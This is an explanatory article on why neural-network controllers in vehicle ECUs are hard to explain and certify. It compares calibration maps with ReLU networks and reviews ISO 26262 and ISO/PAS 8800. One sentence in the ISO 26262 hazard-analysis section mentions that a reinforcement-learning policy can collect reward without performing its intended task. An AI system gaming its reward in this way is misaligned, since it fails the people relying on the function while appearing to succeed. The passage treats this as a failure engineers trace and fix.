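# Explainability of neural-network control functions in production vehicles

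## What does a neural network change in a vehicle control function?

A control function is the software in a vehicle that turns measurements into commands for a physical component, such as an engine, a gearbox or a brake, many times a second. It runs on an embedded computer called an electronic control unit (ECU). In combustion engines, this software still works largely with maps, or look-up tables, which are grids of stored numbers from which the ECU reads an output for the current measurements. Engineers choose the numbers, and an engineer with access to the ECU's data can inspect and change them.

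A trained neural network can compute such outputs too. Research groups have built networks that control engines, gearboxes and hybrid drives, in many cases with better results than conventional controllers, but few have got past the prototype stage. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), whose team includes engineers from Bosch, give the opacity of deep networks as one reason in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* that networks lack explainability and are therefore hard to use in production vehicles. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out and check why a system produced an output. Both teams present a method that keeps the network out of the finished ECU, so this explanation supports their own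 approach, though it may still be correct. Judging it requires knowing what a carmaker gives up when a network replaces a table.

### The air-mass setpoint of a diesel engine

The air-mass setpoint is the target for how much air should enter the combustion chamber per stroke. Kampmeier and colleagues, who worked with the ECU of a two-litre, four-cylinder diesel, describe the effects of a wrong setpoint. If it is too low, the fuel burns incompletely, which produces soot, reduces power and raises the exhaust temperature. A setpoint that is too high can cause the turbocharger to build up excess pressure, and the extra oxygen raises the peak temperature in the chamber, forming more nitrogen oxides (NOx). The right value depends on what the engine is doing, so the ECU needs a rule for setting it.

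The core of that rule is a base map that holds a setpoint for each combination of listed engine speed and quantity of fuel injected per stroke. The engine rarely runs exactly at a listed combination, so the ECU averages the four surrounding setpoints, weighted by their closeness. In an invented example, the map holds 480 and 520 milligrams of air at 1,500 and 1,750 revolutions per minute for 20 milligrams of fuel, and 540 and 580 for 24 milligrams of fuel. If the engine runs at 1,600 revolutions per minute with 21 milligrams of fuel, it is 40 per cent of the way along the speed step and 25 per cent of the way along the fuel step. The setpoint is then 0.45 × 480 + 0.30 × 520 + 0.15 × 540 + 0.10 × 580 = 511 milligrams.

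The ECU adds corrections to this for conditions such as temperature and air pressure, and for acceleration. The result goes to the air-path controller, which moves three actuators: the exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve, which lets burnt gas back into the intake in place of fresh air; the throttle; and the adjustable vanes of the turbocharger. The engine responds, the sensors deliver new values, and the ECU runs the calculation again. This cycle is called the control loop. *Potential of Machine Learning Methods for Robust Performance and Efficient Engine Control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2021) divides an engine controller into parts that recur in most such loops. A setpoint generator chooses the targets. A feedforward controller computes a command from the target, and a feedback controller corrects the command using the measured error. Observers estimate quantities that no sensor measures,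 and a diagnostic system monitors for faults.

Every part has numbers that must be chosen for the particular vehicle, and choosing them is called calibration. *Data-driven parametric optimization for pre-calibration of internal combustion engine controls*, by Meli, Wang and colleagues, lists one-input tables, two-input tables, single constants and the tables' axis points among the data in an engine ECU. Rolfsmeier (2004), writing for the tool maker dSPACE, put the number of calibration parameters in an engine ECU at up to ten thousand. FEV's *Automated and virtual calibration as keys to success* (2016) gives a figure of up to 40,000, and Mobility Engineering Tech's trade article *Calibration and Complexity* gives 30,000 to 50,000. dSPACE and FEV both sell help with calibration, but the figures agree well enough to make the growth credible.

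Calibration takes a lot of work and a long time. According to Garg and colleagues, engineers plan a set of experiments, measure the engine on a test bench, build a model from the data, tune the parameters on the model and then validate them on the bench and on the road. Measuring and tuning take the most time. *Neural Network Modeling of Black Box Controls for Internal Combustion Engine Calibration* (2024) lists the pressures on this process: strict emission rules, short development cycles, more settings to adjust per engine, and more vehicle variants, each of which needs its own calibration even when the engines are similar. Garg and colleagues predicted that map-based control would become infeasible as the number of parameters grew. Five years later, Kampmeier and colleagues still describe it as the normal way to run a combustion engine, and as simple, robust and reliable, which suggests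 that it has not yet become infeasible, though engineers still want to automate calibration.

### How a network comes to compute the same function

A very simple neural network for the setpoint would take the same two inputs and feed them to a row of units, the hidden layer. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, the bias. A unit that outputs this sum when it is positive and zero otherwise is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, plus another constant. In symbols, y = c + Σ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x stands for the inputs.

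Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are good, and there are two main ways to do it. Training by imitation needs examples with answers, such as pairs of operating point and setpoint from an existing map or from test-bench measurements. The training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network can be no better than the answers, but engineers know what it is supposed to reproduce.

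Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the network with numerical rewards instead of correct answers. The network is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the system. After each action, the environment, usually a simulated vehicle, moves to a new state and returns a reward. The sum of the rewards over a run is the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the factor γ is at most 1 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to increase the expected return. During training it also varies the actions at random, because always repeating the current best action would never reveal a better one.

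Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, trained a network in this way to move the EGR valve of a diesel engine. Their reward was

r = −f₁·(NOx mass) − f₂·(soot mass) − f₃·(shortfall in boost pressure) − f₄·(safety correction) − (penalty for failure),

where the factors f₁ to f₄ set how much each item counts, and a failure is a collapse of the simulation or an error in the ECU software. The team found the factors by repeated tuning. It had to adjust the reward again when training moved from pure simulation to a hardware-in-the-loop rig, a test set-up in which a real control unit drives a simulated vehicle. Training in simulation first was worth the trouble: it cut the training time by a factor of 5.9 compared with training on the rig alone.

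Training with a reward appeals to developers because they only have to define a good outcome, without working out how the valve should move in each situation. It also makes the function harder to explain, because the engineers express their intentions in the reward, but the behaviour depends on weights produced by a long optimisation run.

### Where in the loop the network sits

"A neural network in engine control" can mean several things, and the need for explanation differs a good deal between them.

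A network may be used only to estimate a quantity that no sensor in the vehicle measures. *Model Predictive Control of Diesel Engine Emissions Based on Neural Network Modeling* (2023) describes a network that models emissions for a model predictive controller. The controller predicts the effects of different commands to the EGR valve and turbocharger vanes, then applies the best ones. A wrong estimate affects the controller much as a faulty sensor would. Engineers can measure the network's error with an instrument on a test bench because an estimate has a true value to compare against, whereas a command does not.

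A network may also help to tune a conventional controller and never enter the vehicle. *Neural Network Modeling of Black Box Controls for Internal Combustion Engine Calibration* uses one to model the ECU's own control software while engineers calibrate it. The "black box" in the title is the conventional software, with its parallel and nested conditions, rather than the network. When a network is used this way, the ECU ends up with ordinary maps, and anyone who needs to explain the control function can do so from those maps.

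In the correcting role, a conventional controller computes the command and the network adjusts it while the vehicle drives. The best-known form is residual reinforcement learning (RL), in which the learned policy only adds a correction to an existing controller's output. Engineers can cap the correction to limit the damage from a bad one, but the cap does not make the correction easier to understand.

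Finally, the network may replace the conventional function, as Picerno and colleagues' network does. It takes in 13 signals, including engine speed, boost pressure, pedal position, gear and coolant temperature. Its output sets how fast the EGR valve opens or closes, up to 50 per cent of its travel per second. In Garg and colleagues' 2021 survey of the field, most of the work concerned models and estimates, and the few RL studies were still at the research stage. The claim that opacity keeps networks out of production applies fully only to networks that replace a function, and partly to those that correct one.

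### A map and a network side by side

A map with 16 speeds and 16 fuel quantities holds 256 entries, and its grid divides the operating range into 15 × 15 = 225 cells. Each entry away from the edge is a corner of exactly four cells. If an engineer raises it, the setpoint changes only in those four cells, which cover less than 2 per cent of the range on an even grid. Within a cell, interpolation always keeps the setpoint between the lowest and highest of the four corner values.

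A network with the same two inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLUs and one output has 32 input weights, 16 biases, 16 output weights and a final constant. That makes 65 numbers, about a quarter of what the map holds. Each unit divides the operating range along a straight line, with zero on one side and a slope on the other. In each piece between the lines, the network's output is a tilted plane. If the lines are added one at a time, a new line that crosses all m existing lines is cut into m + 1 sections, and each section splits one piece in two. So m lines make at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces, or 137 for 16 units. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) gives this formula. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general formula for any number of inputs, and adds that a network reaches the maximum only if its lines are in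 general position, which with two inputs means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point.

The network has fewer numbers than the map and fewer, simpler pieces, so if engineers find it harder to understand, its size is not the reason.

A network with three units illustrates the problem. Let s be the engine speed and q the fuel quantity, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The units compute A = max(0, s + q − 0.5), B = max(0, q − s) and C = max(0, s − 0.5), and the setpoint in milligrams is 300 + 200A + 100B − 100C. At s = 0.8 and q = 0.6, A is 0.9, B is 0 and C is 0.3, so the setpoint is 300 + 180 − 30 = 450. Suppose the engine produces soot at this point and an engineer wants to raise the setpoint to 468. Raising the weight on q in unit A from 1 to 1.15 achieves this, because A becomes 0.99 and the setpoint becomes 300 + 198 − 30 = 468. The table shows the effect of this change at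 this point and at three others.

| Speed s | Fuel q | Setpoint before | Setpoint after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 450 | 468 | +18 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 490 | 517 | +27 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 380 | 386 | +6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 310 | 310 | 0 |

The output at the point with the soot problem has risen by the required 18 milligrams. It has also moved by 27 milligrams at a point at low speed and high load, where nobody had reported a problem, and it has changed over 89 per cent of the operating range. No single number in the network is a good one to change. Even the least intrusive choices, which belong to unit C, move the output across the whole upper half of the speed range. With the 16 by 16 map, the engineer would raise the four corners of one cell by 18 milligrams, which would change the output in nine of the 225 cells.

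This contrast is partly due to the small size of the example. A 4 by 4 map has 16 numbers, about as many as the three-unit network's 13, and changing one interior entry affects four of its nine cells. Each entry would affect a smaller area in a finer grid. In a bigger network, a single weight will usually matter less at any given point, but it matters over just as wide an area, because adding units does not shrink the area over which each unit is active.

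Fu and Li (2021) note in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even one weight can have a global effect on a network's output. They avoid this by leaving all the weights unchanged and adding a small patch network. Their example is a network with two units, y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), whose output should stay between 0 and 2 but reaches 2.6 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.9. One part of the patch computes the correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂. Another part equals 1 on the linear piece that contains the fault and drops quickly to 0 outside it, so the correction takes effect almost only on that piece. They prove that outputs away from the piece do not change. However, each repair adds units to the network, and the correction applies to the whole piece, which in this example covers 55 per cent of the input square.

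A neural network's learning depends on each weight affecting the output at many operating points. Experience at one point improves the output at others, although for the same reason a repair at one point disturbs the others. Laflamme and colleagues first tried to train a table directly to choose gears for an automatic transmission. The table needed more samples than a network because each entry had to settle independently of its neighbours, and it gave no useful output in situations that training had not covered.

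Both maps and networks are easier to understand with two inputs than with many. A full table for the 13 signals of Picerno and colleagues, with 16 values per signal, would need 16¹³ entries, about 4.5 million billion, which is why engineers split such tasks into a base map and a set of corrections. A network with 13 inputs stays small in memory, but by the general formula a single hidden layer of 64 ReLUs could divide the input space into some 17 trillion pieces. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting these pieces exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, so no efficient general method is known. When engineers find a two-input map more readable than a 13-input network, the reason is therefore partly the map's format and partly that it has only two inputs.

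### What engineers can no longer do in the usual way

A neural network first makes it harder to review the function against physical knowledge. An engineer may know that the air setpoint should rise with the fuel quantity in normal driving, because more fuel needs more oxygen. A 16 by 16 map has 240 pairs of neighbours in the fuel direction. If the value rises in each pair, interpolation ensures that it rises everywhere in between, and a plot of the surface makes any dent easy to see. Kampmeier and colleagues judged their finished map in this way, by its structure and gradients. The three-unit network passes the same test, because its slope in the fuel direction is 200 where A is active plus 100 where B is active, and so is never negative. An engineer can check this on paper but could not do the same for 17 trillion pieces, and a plot shows only two of the 13 inputs at a time.

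A neural network also changes how engineers correct faults. If they find a cold-start stumble or excess smoke in one part of the operating range late in a project, they can correct a map by editing its values for that part. They usually correct a network by training it further on the bad cases, but Fu and Li point out that this does not guarantee that the fault will disappear or that new ones won't appear. Further training can also undo an earlier repair.

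Engineers also have to trace each requirement to the part of the software that meets it, within a development process regulated by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Too much recirculated exhaust gas can stall the engine as the car pulls away, so Picerno and colleagues, in their valve control, set a maximum valve position by hand for that phase, outside the network. They also added a term to the reward that penalises the network whenever its command exceeds the safe one. A reviewer can find the hand-set limit, read its value and test it. The penalty has presumably shaped the weights too, but a reviewer can't identify any weight or group of weights that implements the requirement.

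Fault diagnosis changes in a similar way. If a car comes back with a soot problem at a certain speed and load, an engineer with a data log can look up the four table entries that determine the setpoint and see which one is wrong, and often who changed it and when. With a network, the engineer can replay the log and reproduce the output exactly, but that output is the sum of many small contributions. These come from a training run, a reward and a simulated engine, any of which might have caused the problem.

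Conventional ECU software as a whole is still not transparent. Meli and colleagues note that maps often depend on one another, so changing one can alter the inputs and outputs of others. The four-cell guarantee holds for a single map, but does not extend to the car's emissions after the altered setpoint has passed through corrections, actuators and the engine. The software has tens of thousands of parameters, so no engineer has an overview of everything. A map does give engineers a place to start, and it limits what a given edit can do directly.

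To accommodate a new engine variant, a changed sensor or a new emission limit, an engineer working with maps would edit the affected ones, leave the rest, and retest what the edited maps feed. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once. The new network may behave almost identically in most situations, and often will, but the engineer cannot infer this from the unchanged weights, because there may be none. The evidence gathered for the old version then has to be checked against the new one across the full operating range. For a manufacturer with many variants, this could offset part of the calibration effort that learning was supposed to save. Garg and colleagues note that the RL studies they reviewed did not quantify the effect on calibration effort.

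### Explainable, readable, predictable, safe

Discussions of neural controllers often treat several distinct properties as one. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, notes that the field's terminology is inconsistent. It defines explainability as the property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Because the definition depends on the audience, an explanation that satisfies a calibration engineer may be useless to a court.

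Readability is narrower, and means that a person can directly inspect a controller's whole rule from input to output. This is close to what the March 2025 draft of the same ISO/IEC specification calls intrinsic interpretability. A note in the draft adds that access to the parameters is not enough, and that a structure with millions of them does not usually count. Readability is one route to explainability, and analysing a trained network with a separate method is another. Readability is also a matter of degree, as the three-unit network shows. Anyone can work through its whole rule by hand, but a single edit to it still affects most of the range.

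ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) treats explainability, predictability and robustness under separate headings. It describes predictability as something that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output" (quoted in Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*). Neural controllers are more predictable than their reputation suggests in one respect. An RL policy acts partly at random during training, but engineers can switch the randomness off afterwards, as Kampmeier and colleagues do for validation, and the same inputs then always give the same output. Predicting the output for untested inputs is harder. In a map, the values at the corners of each cell bound the output within it, whereas for a network somebody has to calculate the bounds.

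Safety is separate from explainability. Reviewers can overlook a wrong entry in a perfectly readable map, and that entry can stall the engine. A limit on a network's output holds even if no one understands the network. In Picerno and colleagues' controller, the maximum valve position guards against a stall, and it would do so equally well if the network's weights were random numbers.

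## What do automotive safety standards ask engineers to explain?

In Picerno and colleagues' controller, the hand-set limit on the EGR valve is a small safety requirement that keeps the engine from stalling as the car pulls away. ISO 26262 sets out how engineers get from a danger on the road to a requirement like this, and from there to tested software. The standard covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Its Part 6 deals with software. Following the valve limit through this process shows which steps require someone to read the implementation, and how much of those steps can still be done when the implementation is a matrix of weights.

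### From a hazard to a software requirement

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list malfunctions that could injure someone, such as an engine that dies while the car is turning across oncoming traffic. They rate each one by how severe the injuries could be, how often cars are in that situation and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control. The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. If the team rates the stall at 2 out of 3 for severity, 4 out of 4 for exposure and 2 out of 3 for difficulty of control, the standard's table gives ASIL B. Low ratings give QM, for quality management, which means the company's normal quality process is enough.

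A neural network changes little at this stage. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that a machine-learning component fails as most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, so the usual failure analysis still works. Reinforcement learning can produce surprising failures, such as when a policy collects reward without performing its intended task. They point out that engineers can trace these failures to a fault in the reward, which the existing process can handle.

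The QM class matters for powertrains. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the standard's next edition, excludes a system's nominal performance from its scope. A neural function whose worst error wastes some fuel would therefore probably be classed as QM, and the software methods that ISO 26262 ties to the ASILs would not apply to it. The same reasoning does not exempt a function that controls the EGR valve, because the command that controls nitrogen oxides can also stall the engine.

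The team derives a safety goal from the hazard and refines it into requirements for the system, the hardware and the software. The software requirement for the valve might be that the commanded opening shall not exceed 10 per cent (an invented figure) while the car is pulling away. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write such rules as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input x that meets the precondition, the output F(x) must meet the postcondition. Here the precondition is that the car is pulling away, and the postcondition is F(x) ≤ 10. This specification is partial because it allows any opening from 0 to 10 per cent, whereas a complete one would allow exactly one output for each input.

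ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki's standard example of a function that violates this assumption is a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a group of pixels a pedestrian. Training images have to replace the missing specification, and they never cover every case. Control functions are easier to specify because engineers can define what is dangerous as limits on speeds, pressures and openings, even if nobody knows the best valve position for every driving situation.

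### Reading the design and the unit

Engineers draw the next steps as a V. Down the left side, they refine the requirements into an architecture, then into designs for individual software units, and finally into code, verifying each step against the one before. Up the right side, they test the units, the assembled software and the vehicle. ISO 26262 assumes throughout that the software consists of small parts with clear purposes. It calls for low complexity, naming conventions and a unit specification that describes both behaviour and internal design.

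If the valve limit is a separate software unit, a few lines of code check whether the car is pulling away, compare the command with the limit and pass on the smaller value. If a network learns the limit instead, the unit contains weights. With 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the first weight matrix alone has 832 entries, and none of them represents whether the car is pulling away.

The program that runs the network, by contrast, is a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to zero. It can have low complexity and clear variable names whether the weights are good or bad, so a team could follow these rules exactly and still miss their purpose. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard state the intent of each technique instead. Their example is the rule against using one variable name for several things, which exists to help people understand the code and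 spot mistakes. A trained network has no variable names, but people still need to understand it.

Reviewers then compare the finished unit with its specification. In a walk-through, the developer leads colleagues through the implementation. An inspection is more formal, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it from ASIL B upwards. An inspector can see that somebody has typed 100 instead of 10 in the programmed valve limit, but has nothing comparable to look for in the network. Salay and Czarnecki add that opacity hinders automated checks such as static analysis, because somebody who understands the implementation has to interpret the results.

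Traceability has to work in both directions. A reviewer should be able to trace each hazard to the code that prevents it, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Tracing backward exposes functions that have no requirement. With a neural network, both traces fail. The backward trace fails because an unwanted behaviour has no separate lines of code that a reviewer could check for a missing requirement.

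### What the tests cover

Testing is much less affected. Engineers can derive test cases from the valve requirement, run them at the edge of the pulling-away condition and compare the output with the limit, without knowing what is inside the unit. They can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random.

Structural coverage is the exception, because it concerns the inside of the software unit. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and at ASIL B the standard highly recommends measuring it for both statements and branches. Branch coverage is complete when every decision in the code has gone both ways. Engineers may learn little from complete branch coverage, as the three-unit network from the air-mass example shows. Its setpoint is 300 + 200A + 100B − 100C, and each unit's only decision is whether its sum is positive. At speed 0.8 and fuel 0.6,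 A and C are active and B is not. At speed 0.1 and fuel 0.2, only B is active, so these two tests achieve full branch coverage.

Suppose training had produced weights of 100 for A and +200 for C, instead of 200 and −100. Both tests would still pass, with setpoints of 450 and 310 milligrams. But at speed 0.2 and fuel 0.9, the setpoint would be 430 milligrams instead of 490, and the engine would get too little air.

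A map does no better on this measure. A few tests can exercise every branch of the look-up program for a 16 by 16 map, even though two tests read at most eight of its 256 entries. Engineers check the numbers by inspecting the map and driving with it, because coverage does not show whether they are right. ISO 26262 therefore treats map values as calibration data and has separate requirements for them, including a statement of each value's purpose and valid range. Network weights are also numbers that a fixed program reads, but a team that classified them as calibration data could not meet these requirements, because nobody can state the purpose and valid range of each weight.

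### How many of the methods survive

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011), 34 of them for single units. About 40 per cent of the unit techniques did not apply to machine learning. The rest applied directly or, like walk-throughs, after some adaptation. The highly recommended techniques that still applied directly were mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller. They also advised against replacing a whole chain of functions with one network, because the standard relies on a stable division into components.

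A year later Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods. The eight extra ones match the number of coding guidelines, which the first count had probably left out. This time they separated the effect of opacity from that of a missing specification. For each ASIL, they calculated the score

S = Σ C(m)·R(m) / Σ R(m),

where R(m) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if not. If a list has two highly recommended and two recommended methods, for example, and only one of the highly recommended ones survives, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. They then averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

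| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification available, implementation opaque | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| No specification, implementation readable | 0.50 | 0.52 |

A neural controller with well-stated safety limits is close to the first row. Nearly all the test methods still apply to it, but the verification methods, which include inspection and walk-through, lose about three quarters of their weight. The loss is therefore much greater in reviewing the implementation than in testing it. These scores rest on the researchers' own judgement of what remains usable, and they do not measure how many faults each method would have found.

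Salay and Czarnecki also proposed a gate at the start of development. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely and meet it acceptably with ordinary programming, they must program it. For the valve, this gate leads to the design Picerno and colleagues chose, with a programmed limit outside the network. The network could still choose the opening below that limit, because the gate applies to safety requirements, not performance.

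*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports similar questions from practitioners at six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry. One participant, the truck maker AB Volvo, used a camera system for detecting animals as an example. Participants did not know whether ISO 26262 would class a deep network as a software unit or as a larger component. They also asked what complete test coverage would mean for a network, and whether they could treat a misclassification like a random hardware failure, for which the standard sets target rates. For software, however, ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to keep errors rare and does not require a measured error rate. This approach suits networks poorly because their developers can offer a measured error rate but little of the usual development evidence.

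The same researchers surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, 20 of them from the automotive sector. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared for verifying safety-critical machine learning. Robustness, meaning correct behaviour with poor inputs or in difficult conditions, worried them most, and 29 called it extremely important. Transparency also mattered, but its median rating was one step lower. The respondents were volunteers, and none considered themselves a machine-learning expert. Borg and colleagues expected that new standards would have to close the gap, since they saw no quick fix for ISO 26262.

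### Hazards without a malfunction

Suppose the network opens the valve too far during a cold start at high altitude because its training never included such a start. The ECU is working and the program has run correctly. Whether this counts as a malfunction under ISO 26262 is debatable, because the function did what its training made it do.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without any fault in the system, under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). These hazards can result from sensors or algorithms that are not good enough for a situation, or from foreseeable misuse. Circumstances that expose such a weakness are called triggering conditions. A typical example is low sun that blinds a camera. Engineers have to reduce the risk from the triggering conditions they know and search for unknown ones.

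The cold start fits this pattern well, but ISO 21448 does not apply to it. That standard covers functions that need an accurate picture of the vehicle's surroundings to be safe, such as emergency braking and automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), illustrates the boundary with an engine controller that uses AI to make the engine run better. Such a controller falls outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800. A neural brake controller in an emergency braking system could fall under both, as well as ISO 26262.

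### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires, and what it only suggests

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full standard. The document adapts ISO 26262 to faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448's approach to their weaknesses. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on every product. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI part of the vehicle is acceptably safe.

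Clause 6.7 describes how an AI system comes to cause harm. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA engineers that scores explanation methods against 19 criteria, sets out the causal chain. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which leads to an AI error, and the error can spread through the system until the vehicle behaves dangerously. In the valve example, the triggering condition is the cold start at altitude, and the insufficiency is the lack of such starts in training. The AI error is an opening of, say, 35 per cent, which causes the stall.

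Priyadershi and colleagues say that clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in this chain. They go further by reading the word "causal" strictly. On this reading, engineers must show what would happen if they deliberately changed a condition, and a statistical link between condition and error is not enough. They acknowledge that a looser reading would allow more methods. For an engine controller, the strict reading is not very demanding. A team with a hardware-in-the-loop rig can repeat the same start at different temperatures and air pressures and see when the valve opens too far, without understanding any of the network's weights. But the team can't establish from these experiments that no other triggering conditions exist.

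The document also lists explainability among the safety-related properties of AI, but in an annex. All eight annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but set no requirements. The table shows where the passages that matter most for explanation appear.

| Content | Place in ISO/PAS 8800 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model of how a triggering condition leads to harm | Clause 6.7 | Concept that the safety analysis uses |
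| Assurance argument for the AI system | Clause 8 | Requirement |
| Safety analysis of errors, faults and insufficiencies | Clause 13.3 | Requirement |
| Gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning | Annex C | Guidance |
| Explainability and other safety-related properties | Annex D | Guidance |
| Identifying software units within a neural network | Annex F | Guidance |

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers must justify that the chosen AI technology can meet the safety requirements. Each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. The team must analyse the AI system's outputs for safety and, "where reasonably practicable", its internal elements. Opacity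 would make the internal analysis difficult, and this wording leaves room to argue that it is not practicable. Verification must also give confidence that the system has no unintended functions, which is harder to show for a network than for a program that people can read. Hawkins notes that, for test cases, ISO/PAS 8800 refers back to the familiar methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as boundary values and error guessing.

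Hawkins works through the example of a network that recognises stop signs. One requirement is that it correctly detect a sign in 95 per cent of camera frames within 80 metres. The team specifies what the training images must contain, logs its design decisions, and has other people assemble the verification data. It then tests how much haze the network can tolerate. This evidence covers the data, the development process and the network's performance, and none of it requires understanding how the network reached a particular answer. The example does not address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, and a sign detector, unlike a controller, does not act directly on the vehicle. Still, it suggests that an assurance argument can rest mainly on evidence other than explanations. The University of York's AMLAS guidance takes a similar approach, and AMLAS-RL adapts that guidance to reinforcement learning.

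ISO/PAS 8800 is also difficult to apply to controllers trained with RL. It has a full clause on data sets and a subclause on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. Picerno and colleagues' network learned from a simulated engine and later a test rig, so it had no labelled data set that anyone could check for missing cases. A team would have to apply the data requirements to the simulator instead and show that it covers cold starts, altitude and worn components.

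### Getting from an argument to an ASIL

An engineer who has completed the assurance argument still doesn't know whether the network is good enough for ASIL B. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, identifies this as a gap between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 describes what each ASIL demands but has no specific guidance for machine learning, while ISO/PAS 8800 provides that guidance without defining how an AI system reaches an ASIL.

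Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD propose to close the gap by adding three phases to the development process: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. The output of each phase must have certain properties, including robustness, sound handling of uncertainty, and interpretability. Engineers test for these with methods rated by their rigour, an idea from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. The more effective the test methods, the higher the ASIL that the network can reach. Volkswagen teams already use the concept for driver assistance, but it is still one company's proposal, and an outside assessor could reject it. It also treats interpretability as one property among several, which suggests that a carmaker's own specialists do not expect explanation alone to show that a network is safe.

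Carmakers use Automotive SPICE, an assessment model published by the German automotive industry association VDA, to rate how well their suppliers' development processes work. Version 4.0, from 2023, added four processes for machine learning, covering requirements, architecture, training and the testing of the trained model, as well as a supporting process for managing the data. Assessors here also look for two-way traceability, but between requirements, data, model and test results. A supplier can achieve that without assigning a purpose to each weight. A good rating applies to the supplier's development processes and does not give the resulting network an ASIL.

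### Standards under revision

The rules for conventional software have not changed since 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) is the current edition of the software part, which ISO confirmed after a review in 2024. A third edition is being developed. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024), a project entry from Germany's standards body, lists the new Part 6 as a working draft, with work starting on 21 October 2024. Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management, is further along. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 14 October 2026, and voting runs until early January 2027.

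ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. On 3 March, ISO (2026) received a new proposal for general requirements, as part of a planned series of full international standards. On 16 March it abandoned an earlier proposal for a second part with general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). On 7 October it registered two projects in the planned series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. The general requirements have therefore moved to a document with a higher status.

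Engineers with a neural controller will have to wait for more specific guidance. The new Part 2 is meant to contain requirements that apply to any AI technology and any application, with particular methods such as machine learning left to later parts. The current ISO specification doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail either. Worked examples may come sooner. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), work on a technical report of that name began on 2 June 2026.

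### Do the standards forbid neural controllers?

The current edition of ISO 26262 does not account for machine learning, as Laflamme and colleagues say in their introduction. They also write that a neural-network policy is "prohibited by the automobile software regulations", and give this as their reason for converting theirs into a table. This stronger claim does not follow from the first, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

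ISO 26262 does not prohibit neural networks. Its tables list methods as recommended or highly recommended, and a team may substitute another method if it explains why the substitute meets the same requirement. A team that cannot inspect its network's weights may therefore offer other evidence, but it has to persuade an assessor that the evidence is as good. Functions in the QM (quality management) class do not need this justification.

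The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 names an engine control unit with AI as a product within its scope, which would also make little sense if a ban existed. It states that ISO 26262 alone is considered sufficient for some AI technology, but does not settle whether a small network with a few inputs would qualify. In fairness, Laflamme and colleagues submitted their final revision in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800 came out.

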